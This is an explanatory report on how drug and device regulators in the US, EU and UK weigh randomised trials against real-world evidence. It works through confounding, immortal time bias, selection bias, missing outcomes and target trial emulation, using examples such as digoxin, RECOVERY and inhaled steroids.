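# Real-World Evidence and Randomised Trials in the Regulation of Drugs, Devices and Medical AI

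## What must a regulator decide, and what evidence may it use?

Before a company can sell a medicine, or any but the simplest medical device, it must satisfy a regulator or an authorised inspection body. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees both medicines and devices. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses many new medicines and the European Commission authorises them. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) authorises medicines and oversees devices. Permission to sell covers a stated use, called an indication, such as treating adults with a particular disease. The regulator must judge whether the product works for that use and whether its benefits outweigh its harms. Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease, including software built on machine learning, can count as a device.

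For drugs, the usual proof of benefit is the randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns patients at random to the product or to a comparator, which may be a placebo, another treatment or ordinary care. Regulators also receive non-randomised studies, which compare patients whose doctors chose the drug in ordinary practice with patients whose doctors chose something else.

### What a treatment effect is

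Suppose a patient arrives in hospital with pneumonia and could take a certain drug. Let Y(1) be her outcome if she takes the drug and Y(0) her outcome if she does not, where 1 means that she dies within 28 days and 0 that she survives. The effect of the drug on her is Y(1) − Y(0). A value of −1 means that the drug saves her life, 0 that it makes no difference to her survival, and +1 that it kills her. But she either takes the drug or does not, so only one of the two outcomes happens, and her doctors could not learn the other even from better records.

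Researchers therefore estimate an average effect, which is the death rate if everyone in a group took the drug minus the death rate if nobody in that group did. When everyone takes the drug, the second rate can't be observed. Suppose 1,000 patients take the drug and 200 die. If 250 of them would have died without it, the drug prevented 50 deaths on balance, but if only 150 would have died, it caused 50. Because 200 deaths are consistent with both cases, a company that reports only its treated patients' outcomes has not yet shown that the drug has an effect.

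A comparison group stands in for the missing half. How well it does so depends on the last term of this identity, in which E means "the average of":

observed difference = E[Y(1) − Y(0) among the treated] + (E[Y(0) among the treated] − E[Y(0) among the untreated])

The first term is the effect of the drug on those who took it. The bracket is the difference that would have separated the two groups even if nobody had taken the drug. When doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the bracket is positive and can hide a real benefit, which is one form of confounding. Randomisation brings the bracket to zero on average, though a small trial can still produce unbalanced groups by chance. *Real‐World Data and Real‐World Evidence in Regulatory Decision Making* (Hennessy, Atsuta and colleagues, 2025) points out that randomisation balances the groups on unmeasured factors as well as measured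 ones. It does not prevent problems that arise afterwards, such as patients dropping out or doctors who know the treatment judging its results generously.

### Where the data come from is a separate matter

Real-world data (RWD) are health data collected outside a conventional trial, such as electronic health records, insurance claims and disease registries. Real-world evidence (RWE) is what an analyst concludes from such data about a product's use, benefits or risks. Both definitions closely follow FDA's *Real-World Evidence* page, but official wordings vary, and no internationally harmonised definition exists, according to the EMA's *ICH reflection paper on pursuing opportunities for harmonisation in using real-world data*. (ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and industry agree common technical guidelines.) Among the definitions that Hennessy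 and colleagues collected, FDA's covers routinely collected data, while one from a European research project also includes data that researchers gather themselves, provided they do so in a way that reflects routine practice.

FDA's definition does not specify how patients come to receive their treatment. A trial can assign treatment at random and then follow its patients through routine records. MHRA (2021) is a guideline on such trials. In the simplest design, patients already in a health-record database consent to take part, and researchers assign their treatment at random and read the results from the database. Consent and randomisation are the only changes to the patients' care.

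RECOVERY, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments that began in 2020, shows how this can work. It relied on ordinary hospital staff and existing infrastructure in hospitals across the United Kingdom, according to FDA's 2024 draft guidance *Integrating Randomized Controlled Trials for Drug and Biological Products*. One of the treatments was tocilizumab, an anti-inflammatory drug already sold as Actemra. The main outcome was death within 28 days, and the data on it came from national death records, according to FDA's running list of decisions, *CDER Drug Approvals that Used Real-World Evidence*. FDA approved tocilizumab for certain hospitalised COVID-19 patients in December 2022, partly on the basis of this trial. *Expanding the Use of Real-World Evidence Can Make FDA Regulatory Decisions Faster*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute think tank that argues for more such evidence, puts RECOVERY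 at about 49,000 patients and about $500 per patient, which it estimates is roughly 1.6% of the usual cost per patient of a late-stage trial of an anti-infective drug.

Trials of this general kind began before RECOVERY. In the 1980s Italian researchers tested the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase after heart attacks, using coronary care units throughout the country and no dedicated research sites. More recently the ADAPTABLE trial, which Hennessy and colleagues describe, found its participants through electronic records and patient portals, randomised them to 81 or 325 milligrams of aspirin a day, and held every study visit online.

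In a single-arm trial, by contrast, research staff may take every measurement to a strict protocol, but every patient gets the drug, so there is no randomised comparison group. A study can therefore have excellent data and a poor comparison, or the reverse.

Poor data are a risk in routine records. MHRA treats death as the benchmark outcome because it is objective and can be recorded without the patient attending an appointment. Heart attacks are recorded less reliably, and MHRA cites a finding that British primary care records, hospital admissions data and a disease registry each missed between 25% and 50% of them. If a trial is meant to measure the effect on blood pressure at six months, and clinics do not routinely take a reading then, the researchers have to schedule one. This makes it a hybrid trial, which combines routine data with data collected for the trial. If the records are good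 enough and the outcome is objective enough, MHRA gives a trial run wholly through routine records the same standing as a conventional trial in which patients and doctors also know who is getting which treatment.

### The US legal tests for drugs and devices

Congress set different tests for drugs and devices. Under the U.S. Code, FDA must refuse a new drug that lacks "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. The test for devices, in the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. FDA's more detailed rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010) for drugs and in a separate part (2012) for devices.

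| | Drugs | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Substantial evidence that the drug has its claimed effect, together with adequate tests showing that it is safe | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
| Evidence that counts | Adequate and well-controlled investigations, or one of them plus confirmatory evidence if FDA finds that sufficient | "Valid scientific evidence", which runs from well-controlled investigations through partially controlled studies and studies without matched controls to well-documented case histories and significant human experience with a marketed device |
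| Meaning of "effective" | The drug will have the effect claimed for it under the conditions on its label | The device will give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population |
| A partially controlled study on its own | Cannot support a claim of effectiveness, but can corroborate better studies | Can be enough, if FDA decides that it is |
| Isolated case reports | Do not count | Do not count, except to raise suspicion about a device |

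Neither statutory test contains the word "randomised". The drug regulation requires a valid comparison with a control and recognises five kinds: a placebo, a different dose, no treatment, another active treatment, and a historical control (the documented course of the disease in comparable earlier patients). Under the regulation, studies that run a control group alongside the treated group "ordinarily" assign patients at random. FDA usually reserves historical controls for special circumstances, such as a cancer with high and predictable mortality or an anaesthetic with an obvious effect. Randomised trials therefore dominate drug approval more because of how FDA applies these rules than because of an outright legal ban on other designs.

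The rules for drugs and devices are also more alike than the phrases "substantial evidence" and "reasonable assurance" suggest, because both start from well-controlled investigations. They differ mainly in their exceptions. The head of FDA's drug centre can waive the criteria for well-controlled investigations for a particular drug study, but a company requesting a waiver must explain why the study will still yield substantial evidence. For a device, FDA can base its finding of effectiveness on other valid scientific evidence if it judges that evidence sufficient, and the regulation lists the weaker designs as valid from the outset. Congress has also told FDA to consider the "least burdensome" appropriate way of evaluating a device's effectiveness.

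### How a device reaches the market

US law sorts devices by risk into class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high). A device with no equivalent already on sale falls into class III by default, whatever its actual risk. The class largely determines which of three routes the manufacturer takes.

The most common route for moderate-risk devices is 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. FDA may ask only for the minimum information it needs to decide whether the devices are substantially equivalent. Because the comparison is between two devices, FDA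 can clear a new one without any study of how patients fare with and without it.

De Novo classification is for new kinds of device that carry low or moderate risk. Under the federal regulations (eCFR), a manufacturer can request it after FDA has found the device not substantially equivalent to a predicate, or straight away if no suitable predicate exists. If FDA agrees, it places the device in class I or II and, for class II, sets special controls, which may include performance standards or a patient registry. The device can then serve as a predicate for later 510(k) submissions, so the evidence behind one De Novo decision may support many later devices.

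Class III devices, which include those that sustain life or pose a potentially unreasonable risk of injury, need premarket approval. The manufacturer must use clinical evidence to establish reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the device itself. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) confirms that devices whose function depends on machine learning go through the same routes, and that most so far have come through 510(k).

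In the European Union, the authorities refuse a medicine if its benefits do not outweigh its risks or if the company has not sufficiently shown its efficacy, and UK law applies much the same test. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, private certification organisations called notified bodies, rather than EMA, check all but the lowest-risk devices. The manufacturer must compile a clinical evaluation, which can draw on its own studies, published literature or data on an equivalent device, and then applies the CE mark. The EU uses this one system for devices that the United States divides among its three routes, and scrutiny increases with the risk class. Great Britain has its own approved bodies and UKCA mark but also accepts many devices with a CE mark, while Northern Ireland follows the EU device rules.

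### First approval, new indication and safety monitoring

How much a study can prove to a regulator also depends on what the regulator already knows. It knows least at first approval, when nearly all the evidence about the drug's benefits and harms has to come from the application. Real-world data sometimes contribute at this stage. In November 2025, for example, FDA approved Kygevvi for thymidine kinase 2 deficiency, a rare inherited disease, on evidence that included reviews of medical charts. But FDA's 2018 framework for real-world evidence addresses later decisions, about new indications for approved drugs and about the studies FDA requires after approval.

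A new indication must meet the same statutory test as a first approval, but much of the evidence may already exist. For example, FDA had approved osilodrostat (Isturisa) for Cushing's disease, in which a pituitary tumour makes the body produce too much of the hormone cortisol. In April 2025 FDA extended the approval to excess cortisol from other causes. The original controlled trial was still the main evidence. A French study of past medical records served as confirmatory evidence, alongside a small Japanese trial and the biological argument that a drug which blocks cortisol production should work whatever causes the excess. MHRA considers randomised trials run through routine records best suited to changes like this, because a drug with a known safety profile needs less monitoring.

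After approval, the question is mostly whether a product causes harm that the trials missed. Hennessy and colleagues note that rare and long-term harms are hard to study with randomised designs. The legal threshold also differs from the one for approval. FDA must withdraw a drug if "clinical or other experience, tests, or other scientific data" show it to be unsafe, and the statute does not limit that experience to well-controlled investigations. For devices, when FDA reviews an application for premarket approval, it must consider whether controls after marketing could reduce the effectiveness data it would otherwise require before approval.

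The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) has also treated safety and effectiveness separately. FDA's *M14 General Principles on Planning, Designing, Analyzing, and Reporting of Non-interventional Studies* (2026) adopts a common ICH guideline for non-randomised safety studies of medicines. The same guideline took effect in the EU in March 2026. RAPS's *ICH announces new topics* reported that ICH has approved a concept paper for a guideline on effectiveness, to be called E23.

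The greater openness to real-world data on safety has limits. Before approving Onapgo, an infusion of the Parkinson's drug apomorphine, in February 2025, FDA wanted more information on long-term use at high doses. The company added European medical and pharmacy records on 63 patients to the data on 11 from clinical trials. The European records documented no serious adverse events. FDA counted them towards approval but kept them out of the drug's label because the recording of adverse events had significant limitations.

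## What goes wrong when treated and untreated patients are compared without randomisation?

In ordinary care, doctors and patients choose who takes a drug. A doctor may prescribe it because a patient seems sicker, or a patient may be someone who asks for preventive treatment. These choices can distort a comparison before any analysis begins. Researchers can add errors in how they select patients from a database, count their follow-up time and record their outcomes.

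### What random assignment secures

Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, in unmeasured as well as measured factors, and it also lets researchers calculate how likely a result would be by chance alone. Suppose eight patients enter a trial and four are randomly chosen to get the drug. All four treated patients survive and all four untreated patients die. If the drug did nothing, the same four people would have died whoever was chosen. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose four patients from eight, and only one puts every death in the untreated group, so the probability of this result by chance alone is 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. When doctors choose who gets the drug, the 70 splits are no longer equally likely and nobody knows their probabilities. An analyst can still calculate a 95% confidence interval (a range of effects compatible with the data, allowing for chance), but its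 reliability depends on the assumptions about how the doctors chose.

Randomisation does not control what patients do afterwards. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death from 20% to 10%, but half the patients assigned to it never take it. Their group's risk is then about 15%, and the trial shows half the effect. Comparing only the patients who took the drug would reintroduce self-selection. Drop-out causes a similar problem if patients leave because they feel worse, since their group then looks healthier than it was.

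Randomisation also doesn't make a trial's patients resemble those in ordinary care. Hennessy and colleagues call the difference between results in the two settings the "efficacy-effectiveness gap". In the main trial of digoxin, an old heart drug derived from foxglove, the patients differed from many who are prescribed it. *Digoxin Revisited* (Saad, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that this trial, DIG, randomised 6,800 people with heart failure in 1997, and that 34.8% died on digoxin against 35.1% on placebo. All the participants had a normal heart rhythm. Only about 22% were women, about 14% were non-white and almost half were already taking digoxin, according to *Effects of Digoxin in Heart Failure (HF) With Reduced Ejection Fraction (EF)*. Doctors also prescribe digoxin for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and DIG could not show how it affects those patients. Testing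 digoxin in rheumatic heart disease required a separate trial, with 1,769 patients in India, 72% of them women. In that trial, digoxin lowered the rate of death or new or worsening heart failure from 35.5% to 31.4%.

### Confounding by indication

Confounding by indication arises when the reason for prescribing a drug also affects the outcome. Suppose a drug has no effect on survival, the risk of death is 40% for severe cases and 10% for mild ones, and doctors give the drug mostly to severe cases. A higher proportion of treated than untreated patients will then die, and the drug will appear harmful.

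| | Severe cases | Mild cases | All deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 treated | 700, of whom 280 die | 300, of whom 30 die | 310 | 31% |
| 1,000 untreated | 300, of whom 120 die | 700, of whom 70 die | 190 | 19% |

The risk ratio, which is the treated group's risk divided by the untreated group's, is about 1.63, although the true ratio is 1. An analyst who knows how severe each case was can compare treated and untreated patients of the same severity, and will find no difference in risk among either the severe or the mild cases. But insurance claims often lack disease severity and laboratory results unless researchers link the claims to other records, according to the M14 guideline that FDA adopted in 2026.

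Digoxin has a long record of this kind of confounding, because doctors learned to reserve it for sicker patients. Ziff, Lane and colleagues (2015), in *Safety and efficacy of digoxin*, pooled the studies published since 1960. Digoxin users were on average 2.4 years older than other patients, had weaker hearts and more often had diabetes. The apparent harm shrank as the comparisons improved. (A propensity score is the estimated probability that a patient with given characteristics receives the treatment, and matching on it pairs patients who were about equally likely to get the drug.)

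| Comparison | Patients | Risk ratio for death on digoxin (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-randomised, unadjusted | 331,935 | 1.76 (1.57 to 1.97) |
| Non-randomised, adjusted for recorded differences | 245,049 | 1.61 (1.31 to 1.97) |
| Non-randomised, matched on propensity score | 414,604 | 1.18 (1.09 to 1.26) |
| Randomised trials | 8,406 | 0.99 (0.93 to 1.05) |

Differences between the patients in each row may also explain some of this gap. All seven trials enrolled people with heart failure. The unadjusted ratio was 1.33 in studies limited to heart failure or atrial fibrillation and 2.61 in other populations. But Ziff and colleagues also found that the more a study's two groups differed in diabetes and in the use of diuretics (drugs that clear excess fluid), the more deadly digoxin appeared, which is what confounding would produce. Newer trials have given similar results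 to the old ones on mortality. A pooled analysis of DIG and two recent trials, one of which used the related drug digitoxin, found no significant effect on death and a 25% reduction in episodes of worsening heart failure, as described by Saad and colleagues. By then, worry over the non-randomised results had already helped to lower digoxin's ranking in treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation.

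The error can also make a treatment look better than it is. Healthier and more careful people tend to seek preventive care, so those who get a flu vaccine may already be less likely to die. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, reports that non-randomised studies found about 50% lower mortality among vaccinated elderly people, although influenza accounted for an estimated 10% or less of deaths at that age. Even a perfect vaccine could not prevent deaths from other causes. Nearly half the studies in the review also showed significant "effectiveness" outside the flu season, after adjustment for recorded differences.

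A drug can appear to cause an outcome that was already developing when the doctor prescribed it. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes a preliminary analysis from a Finnish study in which men taking diuretics died of prostate cancer at 2.6 times the rate of non-users. The association was strongest among men who had taken low doses for a year or less shortly before follow-up ended. If diuretics slowly promoted cancer, we would expect a stronger association with higher doses and longer use. The result fits better with doctors prescribing diuretics to men who were already dying.

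### Immortal time bias

Confounding is the problem that researchers writing about bias in drug studies mention most often. It came up in 74 of the 117 articles in the scoping review *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases*. Avoidable design errors are also very common. In *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of 200 non-randomised drug studies in which more than 75% had at least one. In a trial, a patient becomes eligible, is assigned treatment and starts follow-up at the same time. These errors arise when researchers fail to align those three moments.

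Immortal time is a stretch of follow-up in which a patient could not have had the outcome, because of how the researchers defined the groups. Suppose 1,000 patients leave hospital, and some later start a drug that does nothing. Before anyone starts it, 100 patients die. Half of the 900 survivors then take the drug, and 45 people die in each half. A researcher who sorts patients by whether they ever took the drug finds 45 deaths among 450 treated patients (10%) and 145 among 550 untreated patients (26%), because the untreated group includes the 100 who died early. The drug seems to cut the risk of death by more than 60%.

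This would happen even if a coin toss had decided which survivors got the drug. The researcher classified patients as treated or untreated from day one based on a later event, the first prescription, and patients had to survive until then to count as treated. The error makes a drug look more protective than it is, or hides some of its harm.

*Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) examined the problem in studies of inhaled steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that narrows the airways. One study followed 22,620 patients in Ontario after a hospital stay for COPD. Patients counted as users if they filled a steroid prescription within 90 days of discharge. Users died at a 29% lower rate than non-users (hazard ratio 0.71).

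Suissa reworked the result with rounded figures. Each group had 12,000 patients and 9,000 person-years of follow-up (one person-year is one person followed for one year), with 1,000 deaths among users and 1,400 among non-users. That gives 11.1 and 15.6 deaths per 100 person-years, a ratio of 0.71. If users waited 45 days on average for their first prescription, about 1,500 of their person-years came before they had the drug. Counting that time as unexposed gives 1,000 deaths in 7,500 exposed person-years and 1,400 in 10,500 unexposed person-years. Both rates are then 13.3 per 100 person-years, so the comparison no longer shows a benefit.

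The 45-day wait was an assumption, so this arithmetic shows only that the bias was large enough to produce the whole effect. Suissa's group then tested this on the records of 979 patients in Saskatchewan. The Ontario method gave a hazard ratio of 0.69, and counting the time before the first prescription as unexposed raised it to 1.00 (0.79 to 1.26). The randomised trial TORCH later compared steroids alone with placebo and found a hazard ratio for death of 1.06 (0.89 to 1.27). That result is consistent with a small benefit but rules out one of 29%.

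Researchers can make the same mistake by leaving patients out. A British study of the same treatment compared 1,091 patients who got a steroid on the day they left hospital with 538 who got none in the following year. It omitted 2,769 patients who started later. These patients had all gone the first part of the year without dying or returning to hospital, so omitting them left the untreated group with too high a proportion of early deaths and readmissions. The published hazard ratio was 0.69, and Suissa calculates that including the omitted patients would have made it 1.48. A ratio that high may reflect confounding by indication, if doctors gave steroids at discharge to the sickest patients.

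Immortal time bias can be just as large in cancer research. Hansford and colleagues cite an analysis of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which the hazard ratio was 0.56 when immortal time was included and 1.12 when the researchers copied the timing of a trial.

### Selection bias and existing users

Selection bias arises when inclusion in the analysis depends on something connected with both the treatment and the outcome. Hansford and colleagues give the example of a study that compared replacing one knee with replacing both in stages, and included only patients who supplied follow-up data 12 months after surgery. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients are in lasting pain after either operation. If everyone in one group replies, the researchers see 40% in pain. If half the patients in pain in the other group do not reply, the researchers see 20 out of 80, or 25%, and that operation looks better.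 If the patients who did not reply had instead been ones who recovered well, it would have looked worse.

Comparing existing users of a drug with non-users causes a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 people start a drug that gives 50 susceptible people a heart attack in the first year and harms nobody afterwards. If researchers enrol only people who are still taking the drug in the second year and have no heart disease, they will find 950 users and no sign of harm. People who keep taking a treatment for a year also tend to look after their health in other ways. Both effects usually make the drug look safer or more useful than it is, as happened with hormone therapy and heart disease.

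*Chemoprevention of Barrett’s Esophagus* reviewed studies of drug use in people with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Taken together, the studies suggested that acid-suppressing drugs cut the odds of progression towards cancer by 54% and statins by 47%. But every study included people already taking the drugs, and the review rated every one at serious or critical risk of bias. The studies with the worst ratings reported the most extreme effects, which suggests that bias inflated the estimates, though it doesn't prove that the drugs do nothing.

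Including existing users in a study does not always make its results misleading. *Point*, a commentary on whether epidemiologists should study only new users, argues that the size of the error depends on how the risk changes over time. Observational studies of hormone therapy were badly wrong about heart attacks, but their results for blood clots, strokes and cancers of the breast and colon were close to those of the randomised trials.

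### Wrong and missing outcomes

Recording errors do less damage when they affect both groups equally, but they generally still hide part of an effect. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of an event from 10% to 20%. If half the events in each group are missed, the recorded risks are 5% and 10%. The ratio is still 2, but the absolute difference falls from ten percentage points to five. If every event is recorded, but so are false events for 5% of the people who had none, the recorded risks are 14.5% and 24%, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. False diagnoses are a practical worry in billing data, where a single code may only mean that a doctor was ruling the disease out. The flu vaccine studies had a related weakness. None confirmed the virus in a laboratory, and counting illnesses from other causes would tend to make any real protection look smaller.

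When records miss more events in one group than in the other, a drug can appear to have an effect it doesn't have. Suppose a drug makes no difference and 10% of each group have an adverse event. Treated patients see their doctors more often, so the records include 90% of their events but only 60% of those among untreated patients. The recorded rates are then 9% in the treated group and 6% in the untreated group, a ratio of 1.5. Treatment can also reduce contact with doctors, in which case more events are missed among treated patients and the drug looks safer than it is.

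Patient records can omit even deaths. In *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses*, Carrigan, Whipple and colleagues (2019) checked the records of 10,195 Americans with advanced lung cancer against the national death index. Flatiron Health, which employed some of the researchers, supplied the records. The records included about 91% of the deaths. Of the patients whose deaths were missing, 39% had their last recorded visit or treatment within a month of dying and 74% within four months.

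This kind of loss to follow-up is called informative, because the patients who are lost have a different prognosis from those who remain. A standard survival analysis counts lost patients as alive until their last visit, then assumes they fared like the patients still under observation. Here many of the lost patients were about to die, and the missing deaths made median survival look 0.6 to 0.9 months longer than it was. When the researchers randomly deleted more deaths, leaving only 63% to 73% of all deaths in the data, the error grew to 3.3 to 9.7 months.

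Comparisons within the Flatiron data had little error because both groups were missing deaths. The error was somewhat larger when one group had complete death records and the other did not, as can happen when researchers compare a single-arm trial with outside patients. With the sparser data, an apparent benefit could turn into an apparent harm, or the reverse.

Missing baseline data can also mislead, because analysts often drop incomplete records. *Prevalence of Missing Data in the National Cancer Database* reports that 52% of lung cancer patients in this US database lacked at least one of the variables examined in one analysis. Two-year survival was 33.9% among these patients and 43.5% among those with complete records. Survival across both groups was about 38.5%, so an analyst who kept only complete records would overstate it by about five percentage points. Dropping incomplete records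 would also bias a comparison of two treatments if patients on one treatment had more complete records for reasons related to their prognosis.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

Analysts must decide whom to include, when follow-up starts, what counts as exposure and which differences to adjust for. Five such decisions with two options each allow 32 analyses. If a drug does nothing and an analyst runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Analyses of the same patients are not independent, so the chance would be lower, but an analyst who reports only the most striking result will still exaggerate the drug's effect. The error will be in the direction the analyst hoped for, which for a company seeking approval would usually be towards a benefit.

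AFFIRM, a trial of treatments for atrial fibrillation, shows how much decisions about analysis can matter. The trial did not randomise digoxin, but three groups later used its data to study whether the drug was safe. Ziff and colleagues report that the groups reached different conclusions. One group accounted for changes in a patient's digoxin use over time, while another classified patients by their use at the start and included a different set of patients. Saad and colleagues note that an analysis matched on propensity score found no difference in deaths. This does not show that anyone picked a method to get a particular result, and each choice can be defended. But a reader who saw only one of the papers would not learn how much its answer depended on those choices.

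Trial analysts can be selective too, but they normally write their protocol before any outcomes exist, whereas routine records often already contain the outcomes. In its 2024 draft guidance on non-interventional studies, FDA asks companies to finalise the protocol before the study begins, and to check whether a database is suitable without looking at outcomes by treatment group.

### What more data can and cannot cure

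M14 states that bias and confounding "cannot be addressed by increasing sample size". The table of severe and mild cases shows why. With 1,000 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the risk ratio of 1.63 runs from about 1.39 to 1.91. With 100,000, it runs from about 1.61 to 1.66. The larger study estimates the wrong value more precisely, so its interval lies further from the true value of 1. Similarly, the matched studies of digoxin had almost fifty times as many patients as the trials, and their narrow interval of 1.09 to 1.26 excluded the trials' result.

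More information about each patient can reduce biases that adding more patients would not. A severity score lets analysts compare treated and untreated patients who were similarly ill, and linking records to a death register recovers missing deaths. Records that go back far enough show when each person first took the drug, although they still omit people it killed before the database began. If a doctor prescribed on an impression that nobody wrote down, analysts cannot adjust for it, however many hospitals contribute records.

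Immortal time bias is different because the data needed to correct it are usually already available. Suissa removed it from the Saskatchewan study using the same 979 patients and prescription dates. Adding patients would not have removed the bias, since each new user would also have had to survive until the first prescription.

A bigger database can make selective analysis worse, because it offers more subgroups and outcomes to try. Data from new patients help only if the analyst chooses the method first and then applies it unchanged. This protects only against picking a lucky result. If the chosen method is confounded, it will give much the same wrong answer in the new data.

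## How far can study design and statistics correct for missing randomisation?

Researchers can avoid most of the timing and selection errors by planning a non-randomised study as if it were a trial. They need to do this at the outset because, as Hennessy and colleagues note, analysis is unlikely to fix errors in design. Planning does not make the patient groups alike, so researchers also use statistical adjustment, which can account only for recorded differences.

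### Writing the protocol of a trial that nobody will run

In target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could, then copy each part as closely as their data allow. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) explains the method using the example of a trial of hormone therapy (oestrogen plus progestin) and breast cancer.

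| Part of the protocol | Target trial | Copy in insurance claims |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Women within five years of menopause, with no history of cancer and no hormone therapy in the past two years | The same, for women whose records go back at least two years |
| Treatment strategies | Start therapy and continue unless a blood clot, heart attack or cancer occurs; or take none | The same, judged from prescriptions |
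| Assignment | At random, without blinding | By what each woman did, with adjustment for differences between the groups |
| Time zero | Randomisation | The date on which an eligible woman starts therapy or does not |
| Follow-up | Until breast cancer, death, loss to follow-up or five years | The same; a woman who changes insurer counts as lost |
| Outcome | Breast cancer diagnosed by an oncologist | Diagnosis codes, checked against medical records |
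| Estimand (the exact effect to be estimated) | Effect of being assigned to therapy; effect of following the protocol | Effect of starting therapy; effect of following the protocol |
| Analysis | Compare five-year risks, adjusting for drop-out and, for the second effect, for non-adherence | The same, plus adjustment for differences at time zero |

Researchers can't copy every trial with observational data. If the target trial would exclude women whose mammograms show calcium deposits, insurance claims are not enough, because they record that a mammogram took place but not what it found. The researchers then have to decide whether a trial that includes those women would still answer a useful question. They also can't copy a placebo or blinding. Doctors who know that a woman takes hormones may look harder for breast cancer, which would raise the number of diagnoses even if the hormones did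 nothing. Using deaths from an independent register as the outcome avoids this problem.

The choice of estimand can also change the result. In the earlier example, a drug cuts the risk of death from 20% to 10%, but half the patients assigned to it in a trial never take it. The effect of assignment, called the intention-to-treat effect, is a fall of five percentage points. The per-protocol effect, the effect if everyone followed the assigned strategy, is a fall of ten points. In routine records, the closest equivalent of assignment is usually starting the drug, and everyone in that group has taken at least some of it. A trial and an emulation can therefore give different results even if neither is biased.

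### Getting time zero right

A patient should meet the eligibility criteria, join a treatment group and begin follow-up at the same moment, called time zero. Hubbard (2024), in *Target Trial Emulation Potential and Pitfalls*, uses a study of two-dose COVID-19 vaccines to show what happens when these times differ. If researchers start follow-up at the first dose but group people by whether they received the second, the vaccinated group gains immortal time, because its members must have survived until the second dose. If researchers group people at the first dose but start follow-up at the second, they leave out everyone who never received the second dose, which is selection bias. Grouping people and starting follow-up on the same day removes both errors.

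Better study design can correct a very large bias. Hansford and colleagues describe an analysis in which people who had taken statins for more than four years had 77% lower odds of lung cancer than non-users. The analysis grouped patients by how long they eventually took the drug and included existing users. Other researchers then compared people starting statins with people not starting them, using only what was known at time zero. They found a hazard ratio for cancer of 1.02 (0.99 to 1.05), in line with the randomised trials.

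A person can be eligible on many dates. Hernán and Robins describe a different hormone study, open to any postmenopausal woman with no history of chronic disease and no hormone therapy in the past two years. One woman might meet those criteria continuously between the ages of 51 and 65. Researchers can use one eligible date, such as the first, or treat each month as the start of a new small trial and pool the results. Pooling uses more of the data, but the analyst must account for the same woman appearing several times when calculating the margin of error.

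Some strategies look identical at time zero. Suppose researchers want to compare lung cancer surgery within six months of diagnosis with no surgery. A patient who dies in the second month without an operation fits both strategies, and counting that death only against "no surgery" would create immortal time. One solution is to enter two copies of each patient, one under each strategy:

1. If a patient has surgery in month three, follow-up of the "no surgery" copy stops there.
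2. If a patient has had no surgery by month six, follow-up of the "surgery" copy stops there.
3. A death in month two counts once under each strategy.
4. The analyst gives extra weight to similar patients whose follow-up continues, so that they also represent the copies whose follow-up stopped.

In a study of colon cancer, also described by Hansford and colleagues, the older method suggested that a shorter course of chemotherapy more than tripled the death rate (hazard ratio 3.33). Copying and weighting reduced the ratio to 0.96, the same as in a randomised trial. The emulation's confidence interval ran from 0.43 to 2.14, so the match is only limited evidence that the correction worked.

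### New users and active comparators

A new-user design admits only people who have not taken the drug for a set period before follow-up begins, so the analysis includes harms that occur soon after treatment starts. When researchers reanalysed the data from one well-known hormone study by comparing women who started therapy with women who did not, the apparent protection against heart disease became an increased risk, similar to that found in the later trial. The design makes the study smaller, and it addresses whether to start a drug rather than whether to keep taking it.

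An active-comparator design compares people starting the drug with people starting another drug for the same condition. *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data*, for example, sets out a protocol for comparing two classes of blood pressure drug in patients with advanced kidney disease in the Swedish Renal Registry. Everyone in such a study has the condition, and a doctor has decided to treat it, which reduces confounding by indication. Each patient's first prescription also provides an obvious time zero, which non-users lack.

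Some confounding can remain when the comparison group takes another drug. In the earlier example of a useless drug, 70% of treated and 30% of untreated patients were severe cases, and the risk ratio was 1.63. If the untreated patients were replaced by people starting a second useless drug, severe cases might make up 60% of those on the first drug and 50% of those on the second. Their risks of death would then be 28% and 25%, a ratio of 1.12. The error is much smaller, but it would still be statistically significant in a large study. This design also cannot show whether either drug is better than no treatment, because two equally harmful drugs would look the same.

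### What a real emulation has to give up

Few databases allow a trial to be copied in full. *Effects of azithromycin in young adults with cystic fibrosis* (Granger, Todd and colleagues, 2025) is a protocol for emulating a French trial of the antibiotic azithromycin with the UK and US cystic fibrosis registries. The trial compared fixed doses with a placebo, but the registries record neither doses nor adherence, so the emulations compare patients who have a prescription with patients who do not. The emulations also aim to estimate the per-protocol effect, whereas the trial estimated the effect of assignment.

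Time zero is also a compromise. The UK registry gathers most of its data at a yearly review, which records treatment over the past year. In the main UK analysis, the researchers therefore plan to determine who was treated from the review about 12 months after time zero. A patient who began the drug in the eleventh month would count as treated throughout. Both groups include only patients who had a follow-up visit, which excludes anyone who died or left the registry before then. The registry has prescription dates from 2016 onwards, and the researchers plan a second analysis that uses them to date the start of treatment more precisely.

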